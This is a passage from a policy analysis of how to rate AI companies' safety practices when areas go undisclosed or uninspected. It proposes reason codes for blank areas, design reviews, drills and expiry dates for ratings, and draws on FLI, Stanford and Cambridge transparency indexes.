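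Customers must also notice when a lab hasn't reported something. Someone who sees only an average of 2.75 doesn't know that it leaves out two blanks. A lab's claims must also be verifiable, or a bad lab can publish a false one. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

AI companies' behaviour fits the theory only in part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral were among those that stopped. Yet taking part still seemed to help, since scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies saw their draft results and responded. Among the companies that declined in 2025, one said it was not an AI developer and another said its team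 was too busy.

Participation in the Future of Life Institute's survey has been steadier. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part, when the institute rated eight. Five of nine answered in 2026, but xAI no longer did. xAI also fell from fourth place to seventh, but its failure to answer may not explain the drop, because the experts had several other complaints about it.

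Wan and colleagues note that five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all score in the middle of their index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom but see little benefit in reaching the top. If that is right, public scoring can push companies to disclose a little but cannot be relied on to make them disclose everything they know. A rating scheme therefore needs its own rule for scoring areas where a company has disclosed nothing.

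### Three reason codes

A scheme could replace the single blank with three codes for no activity, no inspection and refused access. The NRC's N could cover both a lack of activity and a lack of inspection.

| Code | Effect on the rating | What the auditor should have on file | How a lab might abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No activity | No score for performance | An independent check that nothing happened | By failing to log events |
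| Not inspected | No score, and the area comes first in the next audit | The audit plan and the reason for skipping the area | By delivering documents too late |
| Access refused | The lowest score, marked as a refusal | The request and the lab's reply | By persuading the auditor to write "not inspected" |

With these codes, the lab that expects a 1 in its fifth area would average 2.4 whether it let the auditors in or refused, so it would gain nothing by refusing. If it expected a 2, letting them in would raise its average to 2.6. The lab whose auditors ran out of time would lose no points. Customers could also tell labs that refused from labs that auditors had not reached, so a bad lab could no longer refuse and be mistaken for one the auditors had not reached.

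The mark beside a refusal matters because it distinguishes a 1 given as a penalty for refusing from a 1 based on evidence of poor work, and a customer might respond differently to the two. If a later audit gains access and finds good work, the scheme should replace the penalty with the score the lab has earned.

Labs can abuse these codes. A lab that doesn't want to refuse openly could take 20 days to answer a request in a 21-day audit and then say the auditors ran out of time. Auditors can counter this by setting deadlines at the start and recording a late delivery as a refusal unless the lab has a good reason. The code for no activity is harder to verify because it depends on the lab's own logs. If the auditors cannot check those logs, "not inspected" is the more accurate code.

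Some refusals are legitimate, because a law or a customer's contract may forbid the lab to share certain records. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem with companies that rent computing power and don't know how much energy it uses. They award the point if the company says it doesn't know and names the supplier that has the information. That is fair in an index of transparency, because the company has disclosed all it can. In an adequacy rating, a legitimate reason for refusing should remove the penalty but not earn a score, since it is not evidence of the quality of the hidden work.

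The choice of code also gives auditors a new way to please a lab that pays them. An auditor could write "not inspected" when the lab had refused access, which would be much easier to defend than the false pollution readings that auditors in Gujarat reported for their clients. A scheme could require auditors to publish their requests with the dates of the replies, or have a second body check a sample of the codes.

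Even honest codes would influence only labs that care about their scores. A lab that already has an F may prefer another F to an inspection. Regulators can discourage refusal by making a permit or contract conditional on access, but a scorecard publisher has no such power.

### Three ways to rate a quiet area

If an area was quiet, a rater can review the design of the lab's procedures, stage a drill or carry forward an older rating.

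A design review supports the claim that a procedure could work if staff followed it. It is the obvious place to start because it needs no activity, and SOC 2 auditors can use one to assess a control that nobody needed to use. But reading the documents is not enough. Stelling and colleagues point out that their own method checks whether commitments are present, not whether they are good. Under that method, a company could get credit for promising outside audits and then choose incompetent auditors. A proper design review would work through a scenario, for example by asking who could shut down a misbehaving agent on a Sunday night and whether that person has the necessary access.

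A drill supports the stronger claim that particular staff handled a particular problem on one occasion. An unannounced drill, such as a fake intrusion that a security team plants without telling the staff on duty, also tests whether the lab's monitoring catches the problem. The result may show whether an empty incident log is evidence that no incidents occurred.

One drill is still a small sample. Even if drills are as hard as real incidents, a team would have to pass 14 in a row to show with 95% confidence that it mishandles fewer than one incident in five. Few labs will run that many, so a rater should publish the number of drills and the type of scenario instead of giving a score of 4 for one success.

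An old rating supports only the claim that the area was adequate when someone last examined it. Some rule is needed for when it lapses. Suppose a rater is 96% sure that an area is sound on the day of the audit and wants the rating to expire before that confidence drops below 90%. If the chance that a sound area goes wrong is m each month, the rating can last for

ln(0.90 / 0.96) / ln(1 − m)

months. If m is 0.5%, that is almost 13 months, so a yearly audit would be enough. If m is 2%, it is just over three months. Nobody knows m precisely for an AI lab, but the rater can set a short period for areas that change with every new model and a longer one for, say, the composition of the board.

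Ratings of AI companies can go out of date within a year. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score, 34%, to Anthropic for a framework dated May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. In July, the Future of Life Institute reported that experts on its panel had criticised the new version for weakening the company's commitment to pause development. The 34% doesn't apply to this new version, and an expiry date printed with the score would warn anyone who quotes it as current.

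Stelling and colleagues refused to rely on old evidence. Anthropic had described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but if a practice is missing from the company's current framework, the researchers cannot tell whether the company still follows it or only tried it once. That caution is reasonable after several years, but it would be too strict for a practice that auditors had watched three months earlier.

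The three methods support different claims, so a rater should not average them into one score. For a quiet incident-response team, the entry might read "design rated 3; one unannounced drill, passed in March; no real incidents; last performance rating from 2025, now expired."

### Too many blanks

The strongest practical objection to this approach is that people consult ratings because they want a simple answer. If auditors rated only two of the six areas and gave each a 3, the lab's range would be 1.67 to 3.67, or two-thirds of the scale. An entry with four reason codes and a range that wide would be accurate, but most of the public would learn very little from it. The Future of Life Institute's F for a company that discloses almost nothing is at least easy to understand.

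Blanks also tend to appear where readers most need information. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the AI Agent Index, a collection of what developers publish about their agents. Its researchers found no public information for 198 of 1,350 fields (about 15%), with the gaps concentrated in categories including safety. A reader who knew only that the index was 85% complete would probably overestimate how much it contained about safety, so a scheme should count blanks separately for each subject.

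It would be better to publish an overall grade only when enough areas have scores than to fill the blanks with guesses, which would make the rating simpler but no more informative. The scheme might require scores in five of the six areas, including every area where a failure could cause a catastrophe. The lab with four scores would then get no overall grade, but customers could still see those scores and the two reason codes. If most labs failed to qualify, the codes would show whether the scheme needed more auditors or the labs needed to give auditors more access to their files.

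People who have to decide before they have the missing evidence can be cautious without claiming to know more than they do. An insurer could charge a lab as if its uninspected area had scored a 1, and offer to lower the premium after an inspection. The published rating would stay blank, because the higher premium reflects how much the insurer could lose and is not evidence that the lab's work is poor.
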